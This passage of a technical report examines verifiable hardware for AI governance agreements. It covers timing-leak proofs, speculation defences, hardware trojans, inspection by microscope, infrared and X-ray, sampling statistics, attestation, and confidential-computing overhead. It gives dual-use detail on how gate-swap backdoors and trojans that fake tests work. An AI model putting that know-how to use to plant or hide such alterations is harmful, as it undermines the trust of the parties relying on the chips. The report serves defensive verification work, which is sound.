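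Lau and colleagues proved both correctness and the absence of timing leaks for the RTL of a small pipelined processor, including its branch prediction and interrupts. Their proof compares the processor with an imaginary one that has the same control logic but holds zeros in its data memory in place of the secrets, which avoids having to compare every pair of secrets. Whenever the real processor makes a decision that the contract allows to depend on data, such as which way to branch, the imaginary one copies that decision from the list of permitted leaks. They proved that the two processors' timing matches at every clock cycle. The imaginary processor never had the secrets, so its timing can't depend on them, and neither can the real processor's.

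They then checked, in under a second, that a compiled program for the cipher Salsa20 keeps secrets away from everything on the list. They combined the two results into a single theorem that the program's timing on this processor reveals nothing about the key or the message. The processor runs one program at a time, supports only some RISC-V instructions, and has not yet been tested as part of a working system. But adding branch prediction took less than a day and required no change to the specification, so speculation doesn't necessarily make a proof impractical.

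A less complete security argument has already failed. *BLACKOUT* (2025) extends CHERI, a family of processors with protected pointers, to mark secret data and stop it from influencing timing. The design's security depends on five rules, but it relaxes some of them to keep ordinary function calls efficient. Song, Bognar and colleagues (2026) showed in *SCHERI* that these exceptions leak secrets under speculative execution, and demonstrated two such leaks on the prototype. They proved their own replacement secure, though in a model more abstract than RTL.

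### The remedies

The programmer's half of the contract is to write constant-time code. The program with the table can read both entries, *t*₀ and *t*₁, and compute (1 − *s*)*t*₀ + *st*₁, which takes about 200 ticks for either value of the secret. With 256 entries, it would have to read them all. Compilers tend to replace such code with faster code that leaks again, but *obliv-clang* (2026) found that preventing this adds negligible time on most of its benchmarks. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) measured the slowdown from the code itself, and then from a processor that also encrypts the sensitive values.

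Speculation needs a further remedy. A crude one is a barrier that makes the processor wait until it knows whether its guesses were right. Davoli, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *dfence*, built an instruction that holds back only one marked value and lets everything else continue. It added between 0.2 and 2.5 percent to the area of their test processor, depending on the version. Programmers have to know which values need protection, however. Protecting ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures, meant adding 171 lines to a program of 10,755.

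When programs share a processor, the operating system can keep them from affecting each other's timing. *Time Protection* (2018) proposed this as a counterpart to memory protection and implemented it in seL4, an operating-system kernel with a famous correctness proof. The method has three parts:

- Large caches are big enough to partition, so each program gets its own share.
- Small structures inside the processor are not, so the system flushes them, resetting them to a fixed state, before another program runs.
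- Flushing takes longer when there is more to clear, so the system also pads the switch, waiting until a fixed time before it starts the next program.

The third part suggests a low-overhead defence for a checking chip that runs a single program. If the chip releases every report on a fixed schedule, set by the longest time the work can take, the timing of the reports never reveals variations inside the chip.

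Time protection needs help from the hardware. Sison (2026) reports in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the x86 and Arm processors his group tested could not flush some of their internal structures, so some leaks could not be closed. In *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022) added a flush instruction to a simple RISC-V processor. Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024), in *fence.t.s*, did the same for the OpenC910, a fast commercial design with speculation. After the change, they could no longer detect any signal between two programs that tried to communicate through timing.

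The proof is taking longer than that test. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) notes that seL4's existing proofs of confidentiality don't cover timing. The group first planned to add timing by recording every memory address the kernel touches, but this broke more than 685 steps in the existing proofs. The work was still under way in September 2026.

Partitioned caches have a weakness when two programs legitimately write to the same data, because each program's partition would hold its own copy. In *Partitioned Tags, Shared Data*, Ramkrishnan, McCamant and colleagues (2026) simulated a cache that partitions only the index and keeps one shared copy of the data. This design needs 2.8 percent more cache memory.

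Hardware information-flow tracking gives each wire a second bit, called a taint, that marks whether the wire's value depends on a secret. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. If one input is a public 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, so it reveals nothing and needs no taint. If the public input is 1, the output equals the other input and inherits its taint. *DejaVuzz* (2025) describes the main difficulty, which is that once a taint reaches the control logic it spreads almost everywhere, and the tracker then marks harmless values as secret. Engineers can use tracking in simulation to look for leaks, but it covers only the runs they try, and *SPARC* (2026) reports that tracking every gate doubles the size of the design. They can also build tracking into the chip, which slows every program that uses it.

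The last option is a simple core that runs instructions in order, without speculating. It still has caches and may still have a multiplier whose speed varies, but there is far less to prove. In *FireGuard* (2025), the simple Rocket core occupies 0.061 square millimetres and the speculating BOOM core 1.107 on the same 14-nanometre process, so about 18 Rockets fit in the space of one BOOM. *Ramping Up Open-Source RISC-V Cores* (2025) found that the best in-order core did on average 1.65 times as much work per unit of area as the speculating cores, but that at high clock speeds the speculating OpenC910 used less energy for the same work. Jobs that split into many parts may therefore lose little speed on simple cores, but jobs that have to run step by step will lose more.

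### What the remedies cost in speed

| Remedy | Benchmark | Baseline | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-time code (*Hidden in Plain Sight*) | Small programs, including sorting, ciphers and a neural network | Ordinary versions of the programs | 3% on average |
| The same, with encryption of sensitive values | As above | As above | 241% on average |
| Holding back marked values (Davoli and colleagues) | Cryptographic routines | The same routines, unprotected | None (0.2% faster on average) |
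| Older software defence, with one kind of speculation switched off (same source) | As above | As above | 14% on average, 60% at worst |
| Software protection of every branch, or full barriers (earlier work cited there) | SPEC CPU2017, a standard set of general programs | Unprotected programs | About 150%, or 300% with barriers |
| Flushing and padding at each switch (Wistoff and colleagues) | Splash-2, a set of parallel programs | Switching without either | 1.0% on average, under 1.6% on every program |
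| Partitioned cache with shared data (Ramkrishnan and colleagues) | SPEC CPU2017, simulated | An earlier partitioned cache | Within 0.3% |
| The same cache | Stress tests, nearly all writes to shared data | Less strict sharing | Up to 23% |
| Built-in tracking of secrets (earlier designs cited in *BLACKOUT*) | Various | Unprotected processors | 8 to 35% at best, about tenfold at worst |

Defences against speculation leaks slow programs by anywhere from zero to 300 percent, and most of the difference comes from how much the programmer knows. If the programmer can identify the few values that are secret, the program loses almost no speed. Protecting an arbitrary program means treating every value as a possible secret, which gives up most of the speed that speculation gained. The slowdown is small for a checking chip with a short, fixed program and for most cryptographic routines.

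The slowdown from flushing is low only when switching is rare. The OpenC910 test switched every 10 million ticks and padded each flush to 15,000 ticks, or 0.15 percent of the interval. The rest of the slowdown presumably comes from refilling the emptied caches. If the chip switched a hundred times as often, the padding alone would take up about 15 percent of the interval.

People resist even small slowdowns. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2020) argues that hardware security usually reduces performance, uses more power or takes up chip area, and that known flaws go unfixed because each party tries to shift the burden to another. For *How Much is Performance Worth to Users?*, Hastings, Chilton and Sethumadhavan (2023) offered people money to have their computers slowed down for at least a week. *The Economics of Hardware Security* (Hastings, 2023) reports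 that people became more likely than not to accept at $2.27 a day for a 10 percent slowdown, $4.07 for 20 percent and $4.44 for 30 percent. The corresponding prices were about five times as high in an online survey that didn't slow down anyone's computer.

These prices are for lost speed on personal computers and come from groups of 21 to 24 people. They don't measure how much any security feature slows a machine. A data centre can work out its own price more directly, because a program that takes 10 percent longer needs roughly 10 percent more machines to do the same work in the same time.

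### Matrix multiplication

Large neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, and protecting this work may slow it unusually little. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices by the standard method takes *n*³ multiplications. The order of those multiplications and every address the program reads depend only on the matrices' sizes, not on the numbers in them. The program is therefore already constant-time if the multiplier is, and the processor has hardly anything to predict.

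This is an inference, since none of the measurements above isolates matrix multiplication on an AI chip. *Hidden in Plain Sight* gives it some indirect support. Bitonic sort, which makes the same comparisons whatever the data, took only 1.2 times as long with encryption, because the processor could do other work in the meantime. A small cipher in which each step must wait for the previous one took 19.3 times as long.

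Some shortcuts would spoil the regularity. Chips that skip multiplications by zero run faster when the data contains more zeros. Some networks send different inputs through different parts of the network, and chatbots take longer to produce longer answers. The owner can turn off the first shortcut and pad the others, but would lose some of the speed they provide.

### Leaks that RTL does not describe

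In an RTL model, each wire is 0 or 1 and time passes in whole ticks. In a real chip, transistors draw current when a bit changes, so power use depends on the data, and the current also produces heat and faint radio signals. A proof about the RTL can't rule out leaks through these because the model contains no currents. Lau and colleagues leave power use and timing differences shorter than a tick out of scope, and Song and colleagues leave out power and radio emissions.

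A power leak can also turn into a timing leak. Many processors lower their clock speed when they draw too much power, so a program that takes the same number of clock cycles for every secret may still take longer for some secrets than for others. Davoli and colleagues advise disabling this feature while a processor handles secrets. Matrix multiplication can leak this way too, because the power it uses varies with the numbers being multiplied.

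Masking, a common defence, replaces a secret bit *s* with two bits, a random bit *r* and a second bit that is 0 if *r* and *s* are equal and 1 if they differ. Either bit alone is random, and the circuit works on them separately. Engineers can check whether masking has worked by simulating the circuit's power use before manufacture, but the tools are slow. *SPARC* mentions an earlier tool that took 27 hours to evaluate a small cipher circuit.

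Power leaks probably threaten the verifier more than the prover. The checking chip would sit in the prover's building, where the prover's engineers could attach instruments to it for months and try to extract the signing key. A sealed enclosure can keep their probes away from the chip, and filters on the chip's outgoing signals can protect the prover. Simulation can't determine how much a given chip leaks because its power use depends on the transistors and wires the factory actually made, so someone has to measure the finished chip.

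## Checking that a manufactured chip matches its design

A proof about a design does not show that the factory built that design. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor for Ibex, one of the processors that Ploix and colleagues had checked. The researchers took the finished layout of a 28-nanometre version and replaced two logic gates with two others. The circuit that decides whether a program may use protected memory then approved every request, so any program could have read the keys stored there. The swap does not change the RTL, so every proof about the RTL would still pass. The researchers did not have the altered chip manufactured.

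The third premise is that someone can show the manufactured chip matches the design. Most companies that design chips own no modern factory, so they send a layout file to a contractor, known as a foundry. Dorschel and colleagues point out that one person with access to that file could alter it, and the production line would reproduce the change without anyone else taking part.

### What a trojan looks like

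A chip's layout consists largely of standard cells, which are ready-made patterns for small components such as logic gates and one-bit registers. The foundry supplies a library of hundreds of cell types, and filler cells occupy the gaps. Above the cells are layers of metal wiring, connected vertically by vias. How hard a trojan is to find depends mainly on which of these parts it changes.

| Change | Where it can enter | What can reveal it |
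|---|---|---|
| An extra block, such as a small processor or a few kilobytes of memory | The layout file, or a look-alike chip substituted later | An infrared photograph |
| Ten to a hundred extra cells | The layout file | An electron microscope, and probably an infrared photograph |
| One cell in place of another | The layout file | An electron microscope, unless the two cells look alike |
| A different wire or via, with the same cells | The layout file, or the masks (stencils) that print it | Images of the wiring layers |
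| Different doping, the impurities that determine how a transistor conducts | The masks, or the factory process | Electron microscopy adapted to show doping |

All of these enter after the design is final. If a dishonest designer puts a backdoor in the RTL, the layout will contain it too and the chip will match the layout, so only the proof can catch the backdoor.

In a 2024 talk, *IRIS*, the engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang graded such changes by the price of the equipment that can detect them. Huang put that price at $1,000 to $10,000 for extra blocks, $10,000 to $100,000 for small clusters of cells, and over $1 million for changes to the wiring alone. Huang also thinks hardly anyone looks for these changes. The public checks the label, and companies that find a change have good commercial reasons not to disclose it.

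### Testing from outside

Factories test almost every chip before shipping it. They link the chip's registers into long scan chains, load a pattern of bits through them, let the gates operate, and read out the result. The test is cheap, doesn't damage the chip, and works well against manufacturing faults, which nobody has designed to escape detection.

A trojan can wait for a secret trigger. It can also include logic that recognises the test and gives correct answers until the test ends, as Huang explains in *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, a post on the blog bunniestudios. Customers can rarely run the test themselves, because manufacturers keep the test patterns secret and often disable the scan chains afterwards. But logic that fakes a test takes up space on the chip, so it may be visible under a microscope.

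### Red team against blue team

A scanning electron microscope can show individual transistors, but only on an exposed surface, so inspectors have to grind and etch the chip away to reach them. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well this method finds trojans. One team planted changes, and the other searched for them without knowing what or where they were.

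Nobody could alter the finished chips, so the red team altered the design files, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023). For example, it could imitate an added cell by replacing working logic in the file with filler. The blue team's comparison was the same as if the chips had been altered. The red team made ten changes at random positions in the design file for each of the four chips, four imitating added cells and six imitating replaced ones, for a total of 40 changes among 3.4 million cells.

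The blue team milled and etched each chip from the back and photographed its lowest layer, where the cells are. Software aligned thousands of pictures with the layout and cropped out an image of each cell. It then looked for vias where the layout showed filler, and for cells that didn't resemble others with the same name.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
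| Area inspected | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Hours of computing | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. It also raised 517 false alarms, one for every 6,600 cells. Dirt caused some of them, since a single hair can hide a whole row of cells on the smallest chip. The team expected a clean room and a better microscope to help.

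Dorschel and colleagues re-examined the same pictures to find out which swaps an attacker would prefer, since a real attacker wouldn't choose cells at random. They reduced each type of cell to the positions of its vias, averaging up to 50 examples to remove noise, then checked which type each cell resembled most. This method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the blue team missed. False alarms over replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip, but rose from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65-nanometre chip, where the software misidentified bright specks as vias.

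They also found pairs of cells that do different things but have vias in exactly the same places. The 28-nanometre library had five such pairs, the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one each, and the 65-nanometre library had none, although some of its pairs came close. In most pairs, one cell does the opposite of the other, such as passing a bit on and flipping it. The Ibex backdoor uses pairs like these. A better microscope may not help, because cells grow more alike as they shrink, and Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to be worse at newer nodes.

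Designers can fix this by avoiding the nine types of cell that make up the five identical-looking pairs. An attacker could still insert one, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. In the 28-nanometre Ibex, avoiding these cells increased area by 0.013 percent and power by 0.022 percent, and made the circuit 0.047 percent slower.

The pictures show only the lowest layer. To find a changed wire, inspectors would also have to photograph the wiring layers, removing each one to reach the next. At the 28-nanometre chip's rates, even one layer of an 800-square-millimetre chip, about the size of the largest AI processors, would take one microscope 3.4 years and produce about 300,000 false alarms. Thirty microscopes could finish in six weeks. Newer nodes would take longer, because their cells are smaller and need more magnification.

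### Trojans in the doping

In 2013 Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues described a trojan that alters only the doping of a few transistors, without changing any shapes on the chip. The altered doping is enough to make a gate malfunction. In one of their examples, a random-number generator's output became predictable but still passed its tests.

In 2014 Sugawara and colleagues showed that differences in doping can appear as differences in contrast in an electron microscope's image. Many people had thought that no inspection could find a doping trojan. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) lists doping changes as invisible to electron microscopes, X-rays and infrared, but it is wrong about electron microscopes. Dorschel and colleagues suggest that Sugawara's technique could separate some of their look-alike cells, but they expect uniform images of a whole chip to be expensive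 and difficult to obtain. A doping trojan would therefore escape routine inspection, though a determined rival with a sample chip and enough money might find it.

### Infrared photographs

Electron microscopy destroys the chip being checked, whereas Huang's method, IRIS, leaves it working and soldered to its circuit board. Silicon blocks visible light but starts to let infrared through at wavelengths of about 1,000 nanometres, to which ordinary camera sensors are still slightly sensitive. The inspector removes the camera's infrared filter and shines infrared light on the back of the chip. The camera then records the light reflected by the metal nearest the transistors. The signal is about a hundred times weaker than with visible light, so each exposure takes several seconds.

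A manual imaging setup costs under €300. An automatic one costs about €5,000 and photographs a whole chip in minutes. Owners can therefore check the chip they are about to use, without trusting a courier to take it to a laboratory. The back of the chip must be exposed, which rules out plastic packages, and some manufacturers' silicon scatters too much light.

Infrared imaging can't resolve details much smaller than a micron (1,000 nanometres). That resolution is enough to see individual cells on a 130-nanometre chip. On a 22-nanometre chip, a cell covers only a few pixels, but Huang estimates that the image still rules out hidden logic with more than a couple of dozen one-bit registers.

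Huang proposes combining this limit with a scan test. A trojan that fakes the test needs enough logic to recognise it and compute the correct answers. Designers can make the test more complicated until faking it would take more extra cells than could go unnoticed in the photograph. That means requiring dozens of extra gates at 22 nanometres and hundreds at the newest nodes. The method's weakness is that nobody has proved the minimum number of gates a given test forces an attacker to add. Huang calls the method probabilistic and hopes that formal verification can establish that minimum.

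*Baochip-1x*, another post on the blog, describes a chip that Huang has since helped design for this kind of inspection. The chip is a 22-nanometre security chip about 4 millimetres on a side. The source code is public for every part that computes on data, but not for the internal bus, the USB circuitry or the analogue parts, so a rival would have to trust those parts or test them from outside. A board with the chip costs from $9.50, according to CNX Software's *Dabao board features open-source hardware Baochip-1x RISC-V MCU* (2026).

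In *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), Huang asked how much secret memory such a chip could contain. A few extra kilobytes wouldn't noticeably change the chip's size or power use, and software can't find memory that stays switched off until it receives a password. A photograph would reveal any extra memory block, because even the smallest block is much larger than the finest detail the camera can resolve. An extra row inside an existing block would probably be visible at 22 nanometres, but Huang can't rule it out. Inspection therefore reduces the possible secret memory from kilobytes to a few dozen bytes. That is still enough for a 256-bit key, which takes 32 bytes, although the attacker would also have to hide the logic that uses it.

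### X-rays and the newest chips

X-rays can pass through a chip and have much shorter wavelengths than infrared light. In X-ray ptychography, a narrow beam moves across the sample in overlapping steps while a detector records how each spot scatters the X-rays. A computer then works out what structure would produce these patterns. Repeating the scan from many angles gives a three-dimensional image. *BeST* (2026) used this method to scan part of a commercial 40-nanometre microcontroller, recording 2,116 patterns in a 46-by-46 grid.

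Aidukas and colleagues (2024), in *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography*, imaged part of a commercial chip from the 7-nanometre node at a resolution of 4 nanometres. The transistors of an advanced chip can therefore now be imaged with a non-destructive method.

However, the method is far too slow to image a whole chip. It captured 14,000 resolution elements a second. If each is a cube 4 nanometres wide, the method covers about 3.2 cubic microns an hour, or 130 in the 40 hours of data collection that Fattaruso reports in *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*. At that rate, imaging one square millimetre of a chip with circuitry 5 microns deep, a volume of 5 million cubic microns, would take nearly 180 years. Fattaruso adds that the 40 hours could in theory shrink to one. A square millimetre would then take more than four years, and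 an 800-square-millimetre processor would take about 3,500 years.

Preparing a chip for a "non-destructive" scan can still damage it. Researchers often cut a tiny cylinder out of the chip so that the beam can pass through it from every side, and the *BeST* team thinned its microcontroller from the back. The beam comes from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building.

Laboratory X-ray imaging of chips is improving quickly. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) produced X-rays inside a modified electron microscope by aiming its beam at a platinum film on the back of a chip made with a 130-nanometre process. They imaged about 1,200 cubic microns in just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours with their previous detector, and they think under two hours would have been enough. The resolution was 75 to 80 nanometres,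 which is fine enough to show that chip's wiring but far too coarse for a modern transistor. They too had to thin the chip, on both sides, and they write that the industry still has no great option for rapid, non-destructive in-house imaging at resolutions below 500 nanometres.

| Method | Finest detail | Time for one square millimetre | Equipment | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan test | None (it checks behaviour) | Short, for the whole chip | Factory tester | Yes |
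| Infrared (Huang) | About 1 micron | Seconds | Under €300, or about €5,000 if automatic | Yes |
| Electron microscope, lowest layer at 28 nm (Puschner and colleagues) | Vias within a cell | 37 hours | Electron microscope and skilled operators | No |
| Laboratory X-rays (Fonseca and colleagues) | 75–80 nm | About 3 years | Modified electron microscope | No, because of thinning |
| Synchrotron X-rays (Aidukas and colleagues) | 4 nm | About 180 years | Particle accelerator | Only if preparation spares it |

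The X-ray times are extrapolated from the small samples above. Nobody can currently inspect a whole advanced chip down to its transistors and still use it afterward.

### Destroying some chips to trust the rest

Inspectors can instead destroy a random sample and infer something about the chips that remain. Suppose the factory has altered a fraction *f* of a large batch. A chip picked at random is clean with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* such chips are all clean with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The inspectors therefore catch at least one altered chip with probability

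1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of the chips are bad and the inspectors destroy 300, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad chip, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. So if all 300 are clean, they can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 percent of the batch are bad. More generally, *n* clean samples limit the bad fraction to about 3/*n*, so lowering the limit to 0.1 percent requires destroying 3,000 chips.

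Inspecting a random sample of chips works well when cheating requires altering many of them. Suppose an agreement limits how much computation anyone uses to train a model, and each processor contains a meter that records its computation. If a cheater needs false meters in 10 percent of the processors, inspecting 29 of them at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false meter.

The same sample of 300 chips offers little protection if one bad chip is enough to do harm. If only one of 10,000 chips has been altered, destructively inspecting 300 has a 3 percent chance of finding it. A 95 percent chance would require destroying 9,500.

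The risk from altered chips that escape inspection depends on how many chips go into use. Suppose the inspectors destroy 300 chips and the two sides then pick one more at random as their checking chip. If the factory has altered a fraction *f* of the chips, it succeeds only when the 300 are clean and the last one isn't, which has probability *f*(1 − *f*)³⁰⁰. Altering more chips raises the chance that the chosen one is bad, but also the chance that the inspectors find out. The factory does best by altering one chip in 301, and even then it succeeds only about once in 800 attempts. For this premise alone, that comfortably meets the 98 percent confidence a player needs in the harsher prisoner's dilemma.

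If 10,000 chips go into use and an attack needs only one altered chip, the factory can alter about one in 2,800 and succeed 87 percent of the time. Sampling can therefore protect a few checking chips, but not a data centre full of processors that must all be unaltered.

These figures assume that inspection always recognises an altered chip. If it succeeds only with probability *d*, the fraction *f* in the formula becomes *df*. The blue team missed half of the replaced cells at 28 nanometres, and at that rate inspectors would need about 600 samples instead of 300. Even this estimate is optimistic because it assumes that misses are independent. If every altered chip contains the same swap between two cells that look identical, *d* is zero and no number of samples would reveal the change. Designers need to exclude those cells before sampling begins.

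The two sides must also choose the samples after the factory has finished making the chips, by a method that neither side controls, such as rolling dice in front of both. A factory that knew which chips were going to the laboratory would make sure those matched the design. Each side can take its own samples home to examine, so neither has to trust the other's inspection.

The work is substantial but not unreasonable. At 37 hours per square millimetre, imaging just the lowest layer of 300 chips the size of Baochip-1x would take 30 microscopes about eight months. If each chip were one square millimetre, it would take them 16 days. Both sides therefore gain a lot by keeping a mutually trusted chip small.

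### Finished chips and joint manufacture

Large AI models run on much bigger chips from the newest nodes, and rivals already own a great many of them. EPFL's *X-ray world record* puts the density of advanced chips at more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre, so an 800-square-millimetre processor can have about 80 billion. A pessimistic argument holds that nobody can verify such a chip once it is finished, and that rivals would have to manufacture new ones together. It needs four premises:

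1. A tiny change is enough for a backdoor.
2. Testing from outside can't be relied on to find it.
3. No inspection can show the whole chip in enough detail and leave it usable.
4. Destroying a sample doesn't establish that the remaining chips are clean.

The Ibex backdoor, with its two swapped cells, supports the first claim. The second claim holds for existing processors because Huang's method, which combines photographs with scan tests, works only on chips designed for it.

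The third is true today because imaging is too slow, not because of any law of physics. Scanning a large processor in a week would require synchrotron imaging to be about seven million times faster and the scanner to accept an intact chip. That is a long way off, but Fonseca and colleagues gained a factor of 800 from a new detector, by their own measure, which combines shorter scans with more X-rays collected.

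The fourth premise is only partly right, because sampling works when cheating requires many chips. But inspectors need the chip's layout to compare the samples against, and few makers of advanced processors would give their layouts to a rival. The argument therefore mostly succeeds for finished processors made on the newest process nodes.

Rivals may be able to reach some agreements without trusting those processors. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that a few years of serious effort could make rules about data-centre computing verifiable, even if the data centres handle military secrets. One of their schemes adds narrow-purpose verification hardware to each data centre and sends confidential checks to a separate data centre that both sides have verified. The added hardware can be far simpler than the processors around it, so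 it may be possible to make it on an older process node, with features large enough for inspectors to see, though it would run more slowly.

Where rivals need new advanced chips, joint manufacture would apply Dai's "secure joint construction" inside the factory. Each side would keep a copy of the agreed layout and check that the foundry had received the same file. Dorschel and colleagues already recommend authenticated files, strict limits on access and a log of every change for ordinary high-security chips. Next, the inspectors would examine the masks, whose patterns are usually four times larger than those on the chip. The same masks print thousands of chips, so a clean set provides evidence about every chip that inspecting a sample cannot.

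The inspectors would then have to check that the factory used only those masks. Changing the dose of dopant does not alter the masks, so the inspectors would also need to monitor the machines or destroy some finished chips to examine them. A rival's engineers would therefore spend months inside one of the few factories able to make such chips, close to manufacturing methods that the owner considers among its most valuable secrets. The owner might accept that for one small production run. Inspecting production would not verify the processors already in data centres, which were made without inspectors present.

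## Showing that the checked chip is still the one in use

Suppose both sides have accepted a chip after reading its specification, rerunning the proofs, and destroying 300 others from the same batch without finding an alteration. The chip will then run for years in the prover's building, out of the verifier's sight. The prover could replace it with a look-alike, open it, or load different software. The fourth premise is that the prover can show it has done none of these things.

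### How attestation works

Attestation uses two standard cryptographic tools, digital signatures and hashes. Whoever holds a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, called a hash, that is usually 256 bits long. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

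1. During manufacture, the chip receives a private key that never leaves it. The manufacturer signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. Each time the chip starts, code fixed in the silicon computes the hash of the software before running it. Engineers call this hash a measurement.
3. The verifier sends a new random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number and the measurement.
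4. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the random number, then looks for the measurement on its list of approved software.

Without the random number, the prover could save a good report on Monday, load forbidden software on Tuesday, and send Monday's report again.

An AI server needs more than one report, because an ordinary processor controls the AI chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a system in which the Intel processor and the Nvidia chip each produce a report. The Nvidia chip releases the session keys only after the reports pass the check. The verifier therefore has to trust both manufacturers.

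A valid report is good evidence only under these conditions:

- No copy of the private key exists outside the chip. Anyone with a copy could sign reports on a laptop.
- The manufacturer has certified only keys that are inside genuine chips. A government with power over the manufacturer could order it to certify others.
- The measurement covers everything that affects the result, including software loaded after start-up.
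- The verifier knows what the approved measurement stands for. The surest way is to compile the published source code itself and get the same hash.
- The chip that signs the report is the one doing the work.

To guard against dishonest certificates, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that every party monitoring the factory publish its own table of the chips' public keys. Outsiders would compare the tables, so a manufacturer could not secretly add a key later. The paper also describes how the company EQTY Lab extends the measurement beyond start-up. Keys in the hardware sign a record of the initial software, and a temporary key signs all the code and data that the machine loads during training. An auditor with the complete logs can check how the owner trained the model, but the logs also reveal the owner's methods.

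Attestation identifies the program a chip is running, but establishing what that program does takes a proof of correctness. A CHERIoT-Ibex chip with the bugs that Ploix and colleagues found could have signed accurate reports about its software while letting that software reach memory it should not. If a proof covers a particular program on a particular chip, and attestation shows that the chip is running that program, the verifier can rely on what was proved.

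### Confidential computing and its overhead

Chipmakers already sell attestation as part of confidential computing, which encrypts a program's data whenever it leaves the processor or AI chip. Confidential computing lets customers who rent computers hide their data from the company that operates the machines.

Asad and Grunseid measured the protection's overhead on Nvidia's B200 by running the same work on the same machine with it on and off. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested the older H100 in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on four protected chips in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*.

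| Workload | Chips | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Running a 72-billion-parameter model, tuned software (Asad and Grunseid) | 1 B200 | About 1% less output, 6.5% at worst |
| Running a 229-billion-parameter model, long answers, tuned software (same source) | 4 B200s | 1.5% less output |
| The same model and software, long answers | 8 B200s | About 3% less output |
| The same model and software, short answers | 8 B200s | 14% less output |
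| Running an 8-billion-parameter model, standard software (same source) | 1 B200 | 34 to 39% less output |
| Running models of 7 and 30 billion parameters (Wang and colleagues) | 1 H100 | 15% and 17.5% less output |
| Training models of about 40 billion parameters (Asad and Grunseid) | 8 B200s | 11 to 13% more time |
| The same kind of training with 8-bit arithmetic | 8 B200s | 24% more time |
| Training GPT-2-XL, after tuning (Lee and colleagues) | 4 Nvidia chips | About three times as long |

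The arithmetic runs at almost full speed, and power use doesn't rise. The delays come from moving instructions and data. Encryption adds about 12 millionths of a second each time the ordinary processor hands the B200 a piece of work. In one test, generating the next token (a word or part of a word) for eight users at once involved about 185 such handovers, and the step took 6.79 thousandths of a second with encryption and 4.51 without it. The added delay at each handover accounts for nearly all of the difference. Software that bundles the handovers avoids most of this delay.

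Encrypting traffic between AI chips is harder to avoid. It slowed direct transfers by 11 to 18 percent, which slows training because the chips constantly exchange results. It also slows short answers more than long ones, because the chips exchange a lot of data while processing the user's question, and a long answer spreads that delay over more output. Users of the H100 also waited 22 to 28 percent longer for an answer to begin.

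The low figures should be treated with some caution. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai and probably have a commercial interest in them. They also tested only one server, while the largest models are trained on many. Confidential computing on their system blocks the usual direct route between an AI chip's memory and the network, so data has to take a slower path through the ordinary processors. They did not measure that slowdown, so 11 to 13 percent may be well below the overhead of a large training run.

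### Protecting the chip from its owner

The prover, who owns the machine, has the best reason to extract its signing key. Researchers with physical access have defeated attestation on commercial processors. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) covers this line of work. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia does not claim its confidential computing can withstand sophisticated physical tampering. They think it may be secure enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it. A government could hide such an effort much more easily.

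Makers of hardware security modules, the sealed devices in which banks and others keep their cryptographic keys, have worked on physical protection for decades. Entrust's *Physical Security* distinguishes four kinds of protection. Tamper resistance makes a device hard to open, tamper evidence leaves visible marks, tamper detection senses an attack, and tamper response acts on it, for example by erasing the keys. In one Entrust product, epoxy covers the electronics and a seal closes the outer case. Damage to the epoxy would also be evidence of tampering, but an inspector would have to break the seal to see it.

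According to Thales' *Tamper Protection*, some of the company's modules lock when they detect tampering and stay locked until "the appropriate authority" clears the alarm or someone resets the device. That suits a bank protecting its own keys from thieves. When rivals verify each other's hardware, the owner may be the one tampering, so only the verifier, or both sides together, should be able to clear an alarm.

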